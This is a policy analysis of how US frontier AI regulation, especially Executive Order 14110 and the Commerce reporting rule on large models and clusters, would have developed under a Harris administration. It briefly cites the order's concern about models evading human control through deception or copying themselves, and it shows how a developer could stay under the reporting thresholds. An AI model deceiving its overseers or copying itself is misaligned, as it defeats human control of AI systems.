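# What US frontier AI policy would have been under a Harris administration

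## US frontier AI policy at the 2024 election and what Harris had said about it

When Americans voted on 5 November 2024, federal policy on the most capable artificial intelligence models rested mainly on Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. The order required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The government had also set up a new testing body, the AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce had drafted but not finished two regulations to give parts of the order a firmer legal basis, and members of Congress had introduced bills to establish the institute in law. Vice President Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, had pledged to continue the order's commitments. Donald Trump, who had promised to cancel the order, won the election and revoked it on 20 January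 2025, his first day back in office.

Much of the evidence about what the United States would have done under Harris dates from before the vote, including rule texts, deadlines, speeches and a party platform. In this report, "the continued course" means the case in which she wins and keeps the order in force, and "the actual course" means what the US government did from 20 January 2025 to December 2026.

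### Frontier models and how the law described them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2024 these included the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts them with the previous generation of AI systems, which tended to do one job each, such as recognizing faces. The administration's official definition in October 2024 was "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. A model can therefore drop off the frontier when its competitors improve.

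Legal duties need a steadier term, and the order used "dual-use foundation model." *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the training data without human labels. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The definition applies regardless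 of safeguards, so a developer could not avoid it by training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

Nobody can be sure a model meets this description until it has been tested, but the government wanted reports on training that was still under way or only planned. The order therefore used computing power as a proxy. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For computing clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single datacenter with very fast internal networking.

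A cluster at the limit of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical peak, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the 10^26-operation threshold. Real clusters run well below their peak, so training would take some weeks in practice. An operation count is useful because a company can calculate it before training starts. However, it is only loosely related to danger, since a developer with a more efficient method can reach the same ability with fewer operations. The order therefore told Commerce to keep the conditions up to date.

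### What was in force on election day

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies, and it reaches private companies only where an existing statute gives the government some power over them. It takes effect quickly, and any later president can end it with a signature. A proposed rule is an agency's published draft of a regulation. It isn't binding, and the agency can withdraw it or never finish it. Once the agency has considered public comments and issued a final rule, private parties have to obey it. To repeal a final rule, an agency normally has to propose the repeal, take comments again and give reasons that a court will uphold. Congress can void a recent rule more quickly by joint resolution, but only if the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber overrides a veto, so a rule is fairly safe while the party that wrote it holds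 the White House. A statute is the hardest to remove, because that takes another act of Congress or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional. Even while the statute stands, Congress can withhold money from a body it created, and a president who opposes that body can leave it idle.

Executive orders have little protection from repeal. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order in one paragraph of a longer order, which the legal database CounselStack cites as section 2(ggg). The revocation did not undo the agencies' work under Biden's order. A further order, in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review every policy, directive, regulation and other action that had followed from it. Critics had objected from the start to making AI policy by executive order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *GOP platform distinguishes party from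 Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree."

Section 4 of Executive Order 14110 contained the provisions on frontier models. It gave the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools for checking whether models could assist with nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. Both deadlines fell in July 2024, before the election.

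The reporting duty came next, and here the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute whose power to survey industry gave Commerce a hold on private developers. Companies building or intending to build potential dual-use foundation models had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers;
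- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which amount to the model itself), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, with any steps taken to meet safety objectives.

Until NIST's guidance existed, the third item covered any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Two other paragraphs required Commerce to propose rules on foreign customers of American cloud providers, under a separate statute, which covers economic emergencies. Companies had to inform the government, but none of these provisions let it license a model or delay its release.

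On 24 October, twelve days before the vote, Biden also issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). It made the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the government's main point of contact for voluntary testing of frontier models before and after release. The institute had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation", and to issue guidance to developers on managing risks. Its first yearly report to the president was due within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, so its main tasks under the memorandum would fall to whoever won the election. A senior official told CSIS that the memorandum served as "a formal charter" for the institute, which is a generous description because Biden issued it without Congress and a later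 president could revoke it the same way.

The table lists these instruments and the others that mattered on 5 November 2024, including the safety promises that leading companies made to the White House in 2023.

| Instrument | Status on election day | Duty on developers? | What it would take to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | In force | Only through agencies' existing powers | A new executive order |
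| Reports on models above the 10^26 threshold and on large clusters | In force, under the order and the Defense Production Act | Yes | Revocation of the order, or a decision by Commerce to stop asking |
| Reporting rule (regular quarterly reports) | Proposed, September 2024 | Not until final | Commerce withdraws it or leaves it unfinished |
| Cloud rule (foreign customers and their training runs) | Proposed, January 2024 | Not until final; then on cloud providers | Commerce withdraws it or leaves it unfinished |
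| National Security Memorandum | In force since 24 October 2024 | No | A new presidential directive |
| AI Safety Institute | Operating, without a statute of its own | No | A decision by the president or Commerce, or a cut in funds |
| Pre-deployment testing | Voluntary, by agreement with companies | No | Either side walks away |
| Companies' safety commitments of 2023 | Voluntary | No | A company stops honoring them |
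| Codification of the institute | Before Congress, not enacted | No | The bills lapse when the Congress ends in January 2025 |

Only one measure in the table placed a binding duty on developers of frontier models, and that duty depended on the instrument that is easiest to revoke. The bills in the last row would expire with the outgoing Congress unless it passed them in its final weeks. If they expired, a President Harris would have needed sponsors to reintroduce them.

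### Harris's record as vice president

Harris was the administration's most visible speaker on AI, but it is less clear how much of the policy was hers. The fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (The American Presidency Project, 2023) traces the voluntary commitments of 15 companies to a meeting of chief executives that she convened in May 2023. The most detailed account is *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach*, which the trade outlet FedScoop published in the summer of 2024, when she was the presumptive nominee. Two unnamed people with knowledge of White House operations told FedScoop that she and her office had led the effort, and Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, had told *The New York Times* that the commitments were her idea. These sources were friendly to Harris. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research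 center at George Mason University, thought that she had probably received the task because she already knew the executives, and called her place in the AI portfolio "inconsistent".

The method of negotiating promises from large firms at least matches something Harris had done before she came to Washington. FedScoop reported that as California's attorney general, she reached an agreement with Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook that let users read a mobile app's privacy policy before downloading it.

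Harris's fullest statement on AI is a speech she gave at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order and a day before she joined the British government's summit on AI safety. She began with the dangers that had prompted the summit, including cyberattacks on a new scale and biological weapons designed with AI's help (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She called these threats profound and said they demanded global action. She then described people harmed by AI already in use: an older man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. In each case, she asked whether the harm was not "existential" for that person. She argued that AI safety had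 to cover the "full spectrum" of risk. Fortune (2024) recalled that she "made waves" by shifting attention to these existing harms.

That emphasis matters for frontier policy because most of her examples had little to do with frontier models. An insurer's algorithm or a police department's face-matching software takes far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and the remedies are civil rights law, consumer protection and rules for the government's own use of AI. If Harris had given these harms equal weight as president, she would have had no reason to drop model testing, but she might have spent her time and political capital elsewhere.

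In the rest of the speech, Harris announced the AI Safety Institute and said that developers would have to submit the results of safety tests to the government. She called the companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step toward a safer AI future with more to come", arguing that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the public's safety. She also called for legislation, saying that she and Biden would work with Congress to codify future protections on AI and privacy. On paper, this was a commitment to go beyond voluntary promises, but she named no bill and added the usual condition that a law should strengthen safety "without stifling innovation".

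### What she said in the campaign

As a candidate, Harris said very little about frontier AI policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Harris Accepts Democratic Nomination, Vows Support for Rule of Law* called the mention of AI in her August 2024 convention speech "fleeting". It came in a passage on her duties as commander in chief, where she promised that America, not China, would win the competition for the century. GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?* found little about technology policy in the convention as a whole. In the September debate with Trump, she spoke of winning "the race on A.I. and quantum computing". *Defining Vice President Kamala Harris’ Record on Emerging Global Technologies*, from the advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, collected this line with similar ones. Her campaign website promised support for American leadership in semiconductors, clean energy and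 AI, which the industry group Chamber of Progress welcomed in *Harris’s Agenda Signals Tech Optimism* (2024). In Pittsburgh on 25 September, she said the country would "remain dominant in AI", according to the pool report in The American Presidency Project (2024). Michigan Public (2024) called that speech the longest on economics of her campaign, and she described the vision she set out in it as "pragmatic". All these statements present AI as an industry or a race in which America should lead, and none concerns the testing of frontier models, the 10^26 threshold or the AI Safety Institute.

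The only written pledge about Executive Order 14110 is in the economic policy book of the Harris-Walz campaign (2024). It promised to continue the order's commitments "to strengthen innovation and competitiveness, protect workers and consumers", and to build a skilled federal AI workforce. The pledge matches four of the order's eight guiding principles: innovation, workers, consumers and the government's own capacity. It omits the first principle, that AI must be safe and secure. An economic plan could naturally leave that out, so the omission does not show that Harris planned to drop it. Her supporters quoted the pledge as a general endorsement of the order, but it did not commit her to keeping the reporting duty.

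The 2024 Democratic platform is more specific. The party promised to invest in the AI Safety Institute so that the institute could create "guidelines, tools, benchmarks, and best practices" for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and to prioritize funding for safety research. The AI passage contains no promise to finish the two Commerce rules or to write the institute into law, and companies could still choose whether to follow the guidelines. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for binding safety laws, welcomed the money for the institute in *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024), but observed that the party's AI proposals, apart from a ban on voice impersonation, seemed to have no means of enforcement.

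The platform is also flawed as evidence about Harris because the party wrote it for Biden. Axios' *Democrats unveil 2024 platform ahead of convention kickoff* (2024) reported that the committee had finished it before Biden withdrew, and the text still refers to his second term. The Japan Times (2024) noted that the platform was nonbinding and gave no details of Harris's views. It is good evidence of what the people who ran Democratic AI policy wanted in mid-2024. Many of them would presumably have joined her administration, but she never made those appointments.

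Analysts who forecast her policy before the vote mostly expected continuity. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on AI rights in Biden's White House, told FedScoop that voters could "anticipate continuity", including with the order. *What Would a Harris Presidency Mean for U.S. AI Regulation?* (2024), from Digital Planet at Tufts University, summarized her stated vision as a balance of public safety and progress. In *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the election, the British institute Chatham House expected deadlock in Congress. This would make new legal authority hard to obtain and leave Commerce in charge by default, though its secretary had said it was not a regulatory department. Chatham House also expected industry to remain a strong influence on policy, and thought that talk of safety might give way to talk of security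 whoever won.

The agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of the analysts relied on the same few speeches and documents. Chatham House's forecast is the most useful because it is based on constraints that would have bound any Democratic president, so it depends less on guessing what Harris thought.

### Rules for the reconstruction

The reconstruction changes only the result of the presidential election and whatever follows from it. It holds fixed the pace of technical progress, competition from Chinese developers, and the capability shocks of 2025 and 2026, when new models suddenly showed abilities with consequences for security. Otherwise, an author could give Harris an easier or harder world than the one Trump faced and then attribute the difference to her policy. But federal policy can affect how fast American companies move and which chips Chinese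 companies obtain, so holding these things fixed will tend to understate any difference a Harris presidency would have made.

A Harris victory would have changed policy from election night, well before her inauguration. Biden's officials would not have done some of what they did in their last eleven weeks, because an administration that expects a friendly successor has less reason to rush out its rules. It is less clear who would have controlled Congress. Republicans won a 53-seat Senate majority in 2024, and a narrow Harris victory would probably not have reversed enough races for them to lose it. Their House majority was so thin that Democrats might have won that chamber instead.

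Every claim about the continued course carries one of three grades:

- **Documented:** a text or record shows it directly. The April 2025 deadline for testing two frontier models is documented. That the institute would have met it under Harris is not.
- **Inferred:** it follows from documents together with an assumption that the reader can see and dispute. Republican control of the Senate is inferred.
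- **Speculative:** it is a guess, perhaps a reasonable one, that no document settles. Control of the House is speculative, and so is Harris's reaction to any particular event after January 2025.

The most serious objection to predicting Harris's policy from Biden's is that she might have departed from his course. Her London speech, which repeatedly says "President Biden and I", is weak evidence of what she would have done as president, because vice presidents speak for the administration they serve. When she spoke for herself during the campaign, she talked about dominance, pragmatism and working with business. PYMNTS's *Democratic Party Emphasizes Tech Regulation and Competition in 2024 Platform* (2024) reported that donors were pressing her to abandon Biden's antitrust policy, and they could have pressed her on AI as well. David Evan Harris, who studies AI at Berkeley's business school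 and admired her London speech, told FedScoop not to expect "bold stands" against the wishes of the major technology companies.

Some later evidence seems to point the same way. In July 2025 the center-left think tank Third Way published an AI agenda that treated Democrats as too pessimistic about the technology, according to Semafor's *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda*. That same week the New Democrat Coalition, a group of House moderates, released a platform titled "An Innovation Agenda", according to Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025). Both documents are weak evidence because they appeared after Harris lost and in the same week as Trump's own AI plan, so the shift in tone may be a result of the election outcome that the counterfactual reverses.

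She could also have been stricter than the order. Her London remarks about companies that choose profit over safety were sharper than anything in it, and the Center for AI Policy counted four Democratic senators who already accepted the need for mandatory outside evaluations.

Harris's narrow written pledge to continue the order's commitments, her public identification with the AI Safety Institute, and inertia all make either kind of departure less likely. Inertia matters most, but it affects the rows of the table differently. An executive order doesn't need renewal, so Harris could have kept the order and its reporting duty by doing nothing, and it is a firm inference that both would have survived. Inertia works against the unfinished items, because Commerce had to complete the two rules amid competing priorities, and a president who preferred negotiated promises might have let them wait.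 It is a weaker inference that she would have finished them. How hard she would have pushed Congress for a law is speculative.

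## The Commerce rule on reporting large models and computing clusters

The reporting rule was Commerce's attempt to turn the order's reporting duty into a standing regulation. By the election, companies had already answered one round of questions under that duty. On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of Commerce that runs export controls and surveys defense industries, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. But BIS would have had to send a new survey whenever it wanted newer information. On 11 September 2024, it published a proposal for regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

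### Who would have had to report

The proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", a much wider group than the few AI companies BIS had in mind. It included every US citizen and permanent resident, every entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and nonprofits counted as companies. The rule did not cover a Chinese laboratory training a model in China. On a plain reading, it also did not cover a subsidiary that an American company incorporated and ran abroad, because the text mentioned only branches.

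A covered person had to report only if it did one of two things, or planned to within six months. One was to conduct "any AI model training run" that used more than 10^26 operations. The model did not have to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, so a company could not avoid reporting by arguing that its model was harmless. BIS counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. A separate survey would cover models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

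The other trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. The cluster had to have a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, not counting the higher speeds some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data, and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines. Executive Order 14110 had set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits per second and had covered only machines in a single datacenter. BIS's higher threshold excluded some older equipment. BIS also left out the single-datacenter condition, so a campus of linked buildings could count as one cluster.

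BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It also estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, and 1,000 hours each if only five reported. Either figure is small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

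### Notices, questions and deadlines

Reporting would have had two stages. In the first, a company with something to report would email BIS a short notice each quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January. The notice would identify any triggering activity planned for the six months after that date. According to the Federal Register, it was also meant to cover such activity in the quarter just ended.

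BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it. It would have seven days to answer any clarifying questions, though it could request more time. BIS set itself no deadline for sending the first questions.

The questions had to cover the order's three subjects, so a company would describe how it protected its training process and weights, and report any red-team results along with the steps it had taken in response. A fourth heading covered any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security, and the list was open-ended. The proposal did not require anyone to run tests, so a developer that had done no red-teaming could truthfully answer that it had no results.

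The text was less clear about which models the questions covered. In the regulation itself, BIS repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which sets no minimum number of training operations. Read literally, the regulation could subject a company that met either trigger to questions about all its dual-use models, including those below 10^26 operations. In its introduction, however, BIS described the requirements as applying to models that meet the technical conditions. A final rule would have had to settle which models were covered, and the choice matters a good deal for how well the rule would have worked in 2026.

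Once a company had reported, it had to send a notice of no activity in each of seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

### A worked example

Nvidia's H100, the chip that many leading developers were buying in 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The cluster trigger therefore takes about 100,000 of them:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5 chips.

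In training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. If the cluster achieves 40% of its peak, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and it reaches the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million. The chip count also depends on the number format, which BIS did not specify. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 chips would be enough if BIS counted operations in that format.

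Suppose the final rule is in force by autumn 2025. An American company plans to complete a cluster slightly above the reporting threshold on 1 February 2026 and start a training run on 1 March. The dates when BIS sends its questions are invented.

| Date | What happens | What the company files |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Notice covering plans to 15 April 2026 | Lists the planned cluster and training run |
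| 1 November 2025 | BIS sends questions | |
| 1 December 2025 | Answers due | Training plans, security measures and planned control of the weights; no test results yet |
| 15 January 2026 | Notice covering plans to 15 July | Lists both again, with any changes |
| 1 March 2026 | Training starts | |
| 30 March 2026 | The run passes 10^26 operations | |
| 15 April 2026 | Notice for the first quarter, with plans to 15 October | Reports the cluster and the run, and lists new plans |
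| 22 April 2026 | BIS sends questions | |
| 22 May 2026 | Answers due | Results of any red-team tests, and steps taken in response |

The government would learn about the cluster and the run four to five months before training began, which is the most useful part of the scheme. The safety information would arrive much later. The proposal didn't tie reports to release dates, so if the company released the model on 10 May, BIS could receive the first red-team results twelve days later.

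A company could also plan and finish a training run between quarterly notices, which are about 91 days apart. If it decided on 20 April to start a 29-day run, it could finish before its next notice on 15 July. Few companies plan a $140 million run that quickly. But as chips improve and clusters grow, runs above the threshold become shorter and cheaper, so more of them could fall between two notices.

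### From the proposal to a final rule

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024 after 30 days, the minimum the Defense Production Act allows for a regulation issued under it. BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, the collection and storage of the data, and the thresholds.

Storage was the most awkward of the three. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", and one agency would hold the locations of the country's largest AI clusters and descriptions of how each company guarded its model weights. Companies would send the first notices to an ordinary email address. In 2023 hackers based in China had broken into the email account of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, so companies had good reason to ask for a secure channel. BIS could have provided one without changing the substance of the rule.

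A company could fairly argue that plans six months ahead are often guesses, and that quarterly reports would produce a stream of corrections. Supporters of stricter oversight complained instead that a quarterly cycle is slow compared with a month-long training run, as the worked example shows. The open-ended fourth heading of the questions was also likely to worry companies, since their lawyers could not know in advance what BIS might ask. Some critics objected to the whole approach. Thierer's complaint about AI law "by executive decree" has some force against a rule that took its content from an executive order and its authority from a statute written for the Korean War.

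After considering the comments, BIS would have sent a final text to the White House. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major rules for the president, would have had to clear it because the proposal counted as a "significant regulatory action". That review normally takes up to 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. BIS planned to avoid seeking a new clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits the forms that agencies can impose, by using the one it already had for its industry surveys.

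Rules on related subjects give a rough idea of the total time:

| Rule | Proposed | Final | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce ban on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars | September 2024 | January 2025 | Under 4 months |
| Treasury limits on investment in Chinese technology | July 2024 | November 2024 | Over 4 months |
| Commerce conditions on semiconductor subsidies | March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 months |
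| Treasury reports on the owners of companies | December 2021 | September 2022 | Nearly 10 months |
| Cloud rule | January 2024 | Unfinished at the election | Over 9 months |

The two quickest rules came near the end of Biden's term, when officials wanted to finish before a possible change of government. The same pace would have produced a final reporting rule in January 2025. If Harris had won, her officials would have had less reason to hurry, and a new commerce secretary would probably have wanted time to review the text. At the pace of the third and fourth rules, the final rule would have appeared between March and July 2025, with the first notices due on 15 July or 15 October. These dates are speculative. The last row shows that Commerce could let a rule of this kind stall. Delay would have done less harm here than for most rules, because BIS could continue to collect the information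 by survey while the order stood.

### Whether the courts would have upheld it

The order told Commerce to use the Defense Production Act but could not expand the powers the act grants. Section 705 of the act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to carry out the act. This expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Willful refusal to comply is a crime, punishable by up to $10,000 in fines or a year in prison.

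BIS gave three reasons why frontier models fall under that power. Defense manufacturers would need access to the models, so the government had to know how many companies were building them. The models had to be reliable and secure enough for military use, so the government needed information about testing and cybersecurity. And the defense industry had to prepare for enemies or terrorists who might use such models, so the government needed to know about dangerous capabilities.

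The first reason is close to what BIS surveys have always done. According to the Federal Register, most collect data on matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and research spending, and some add a few non-standard questions. In the actual course of events, the Pentagon and BIS announced a typical one in November 2026, when Newsroom America reported that they would survey about 500 manufacturers on what was holding back industrial 3D printing in defense. The second reason is also reasonable, because a buyer of software for missiles needs to know whether it works. The third is the weakest. Whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen matters greatly for public safety, but it bears only indirectly on the capacity of American industry. A challenger would have concentrated on that part of the rule.

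The Supreme Court had made such challenges easier in June 2024. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, it ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and required judges to decide the best reading for themselves. But the Court also recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, with words such as "appropriate". Section 705 includes both that word and "in his discretion", which would have left BIS in a better position than most agencies defending a new rule.

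A challenger could also have relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political importance. The proposal's best defense was its modest scale. Even at $200 an hour, 5,000 hours of paperwork would cost some of the richest companies in the world a combined $1 million a year. The doctrine would have been a greater threat to a rule that used section 705 to license models or delay their release.

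Critics of the act could have argued more broadly that its use had drifted. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The law professor Dan Farber is less surprised by the act's breadth. He writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) that it reads like a wartime law that contemplates fairly heavy-handed economic control. Both were writing mainly about powers to direct or fund production, which are far more intrusive than a reporting requirement. If courts tolerated those uses, they would have struggled to explain why BIS could not ask about a computing cluster.

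Companies could also have argued that the reports were compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Two decisions by the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states supported this argument. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the reports were for the state and not for publication. In September, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made social media companies report on how they moderated categories such as hate speech. Both laws required companies to give opinions on controversial speech.

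Most of the BIS questions concerned facts, such as where a cluster is, who holds the weights and what a test found. Section 705 bars the government from disclosing the answers unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. The factual questions would probably have survived a court challenge. The fourth heading was more vulnerable, because a question about "risks" can amount to a demand for a company's opinion of its own product. A court could have struck down that heading and left the rest in force.

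The core of the rule would probably have survived in court, and companies might never have sued. Those that wanted government contracts, export permission and good relations with Commerce had little to gain from fighting over eight weeks of staff time.

### Congress and the expiry of the act

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress void a recent rule by joint resolution. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, and if it succeeds, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule. If Biden's officials had rushed out the reporting rule in January 2025, the new Republican Congress could have passed such a resolution and Trump could have signed it. Harris would have vetoed it, and with 53 Republican senators, an override would have needed at least 14 Democrats in the Senate alone.

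Harris's veto would have been much less useful on 30 September 2025, when most of the Defense Production Act, including section 705, was due to expire, because she would have needed Congress to pass a renewal. Without one, BIS would have lost both the legal basis for the quarterly reports and the power to send compulsory surveys in their place. A renewal bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate unless it passed through a special budget procedure, and it would have given Republicans an obvious chance to add a sentence excluding AI models from section 705.

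In reality, the act remained in use after the expiry date, although some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* covers a memorandum of 11 June 2026, in which Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". That wording comes from section 708, which deals with voluntary agreements among companies and has no expiry date, so the memorandum does not show that section 705 was still in force. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes an October 2026 plan to increase fuel production with funding from a part of the act that did have an expiry date. The 3D printing survey is the closest evidence for the reporting rule, because it is the kind of study that section 705 authorizes. It is reasonable to infer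 that the survey power was still available, or available again, in late 2026.

A Republican Congress would probably have wanted these powers under Harris too, since the Pentagon uses the act to secure munitions and scarce materials, so a long lapse is unlikely. The conditions for renewal are harder to guess. Renewal was the greatest threat to the reporting rule, greater than any lawsuit, because Republicans who had attacked Biden's order could have demanded that the rule be dropped in exchange. Harris would then have had to weigh a reporting requirement for about 15 companies against the supply of missiles. If Republicans had insisted, she might well have given way, though this is speculative.

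### How the threshold would have aged

If the rule had survived all of this, it would have run into a technical problem that BIS had only partly foreseen. BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as AI advanced, and noted that Commerce would update the technical conditions, which "may limit the number of additional impacted entities". BIS evidently expected to raise the thresholds, but by 2026 there was a strong argument for lowering one of them.

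On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company's models had improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms and argued that computing power was no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

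The disclosure alarmed some people who had hoped to control AI by monitoring computing power. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for most proposed international agreements of that kind, and added that Anthropic's figure included reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by practicing tasks. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in Kaplan's statement leaves room for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos and Fable line, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives a higher estimate of around 10^27 for leading models. For Claude, Kaplan's statement deserves more weight, because he had access to the company's records.

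The rule would therefore probably have covered the largest models of 2026 but missed others at or near the frontier. When Biden signed the order, its threshold was above almost every model in use, on the assumption that more capable models would exceed it. Many models have since become more capable while staying below the threshold.

Reinforcement learning also makes the threshold harder to apply. Radar Digital reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The improvement came from work done after pretraining. BIS had sensibly included reinforcement learning in its definition of training, but it defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns and did not make clear whether to add the stages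 together. If a company spent 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be above the threshold, but each stage would be below it.

### Whether the cluster trigger would have closed the gap

Under the cluster trigger, a company with 100,000 fast chips would have had to report them whatever it trained. On the broad reading of the text, BIS could then have asked about all of that company's dual-use models, including those below 10^26. It could have done the same with a company that reported one very large model. For example, if Anthropic had filed a notice for a Fable model, BIS could have asked about its smaller models in the same letter. On the narrow reading in the introduction, BIS could not have asked about models below 10^26 in either case.

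Ownership is a harder problem, because the trigger applies to whoever acquires, develops or comes into possession of a cluster, and AI developers often rent. In October 2025 Amazon announced that Project Rainier, a cluster it had built for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, was in operation. Each chip performs more than 6 × 10^14 operations per second, so the cluster's total is about three times the trigger. Amazon would have had to report the cluster but could not have described Anthropic's red-team results. In the final rule, BIS would have needed to settle questions such as whether a customer that uses most of a cluster "possesses" it.

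A careful developer could also have stayed below both triggers. Nesov guessed, from outside the company, that Anthropic had trained its Opus 4 models with computing power equal to about 25,000 H100s. Any cluster of that size has a peak of 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second, a quarter of the trigger for clusters. At 40% utilization, it performs 10^25 operations in about twelve days and takes 116 days to reach 10^26. A company could stop training after 110 days with a very capable model and not have to report to BIS.

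The obvious remedy is a lower threshold. At 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, the rule would have covered many more of the models that Kaplan described. The objection is cost. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft safety bill with a threshold of 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the bill would extend to startups far from the frontier. According to EconoTimes, he later argued that large laboratories could absorb the expense more easily than small ones.

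That argument is stronger against a law with extensive safety duties than against a reporting rule. At the same illustrative $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. Eight weeks of staff time at $200 an hour costs about $67,000, or about 0.5% of that. Sacks has a better point about the future, when cheaper chips will let ordinary companies pass 10^25 as well and BIS would receive many reports about unremarkable models.

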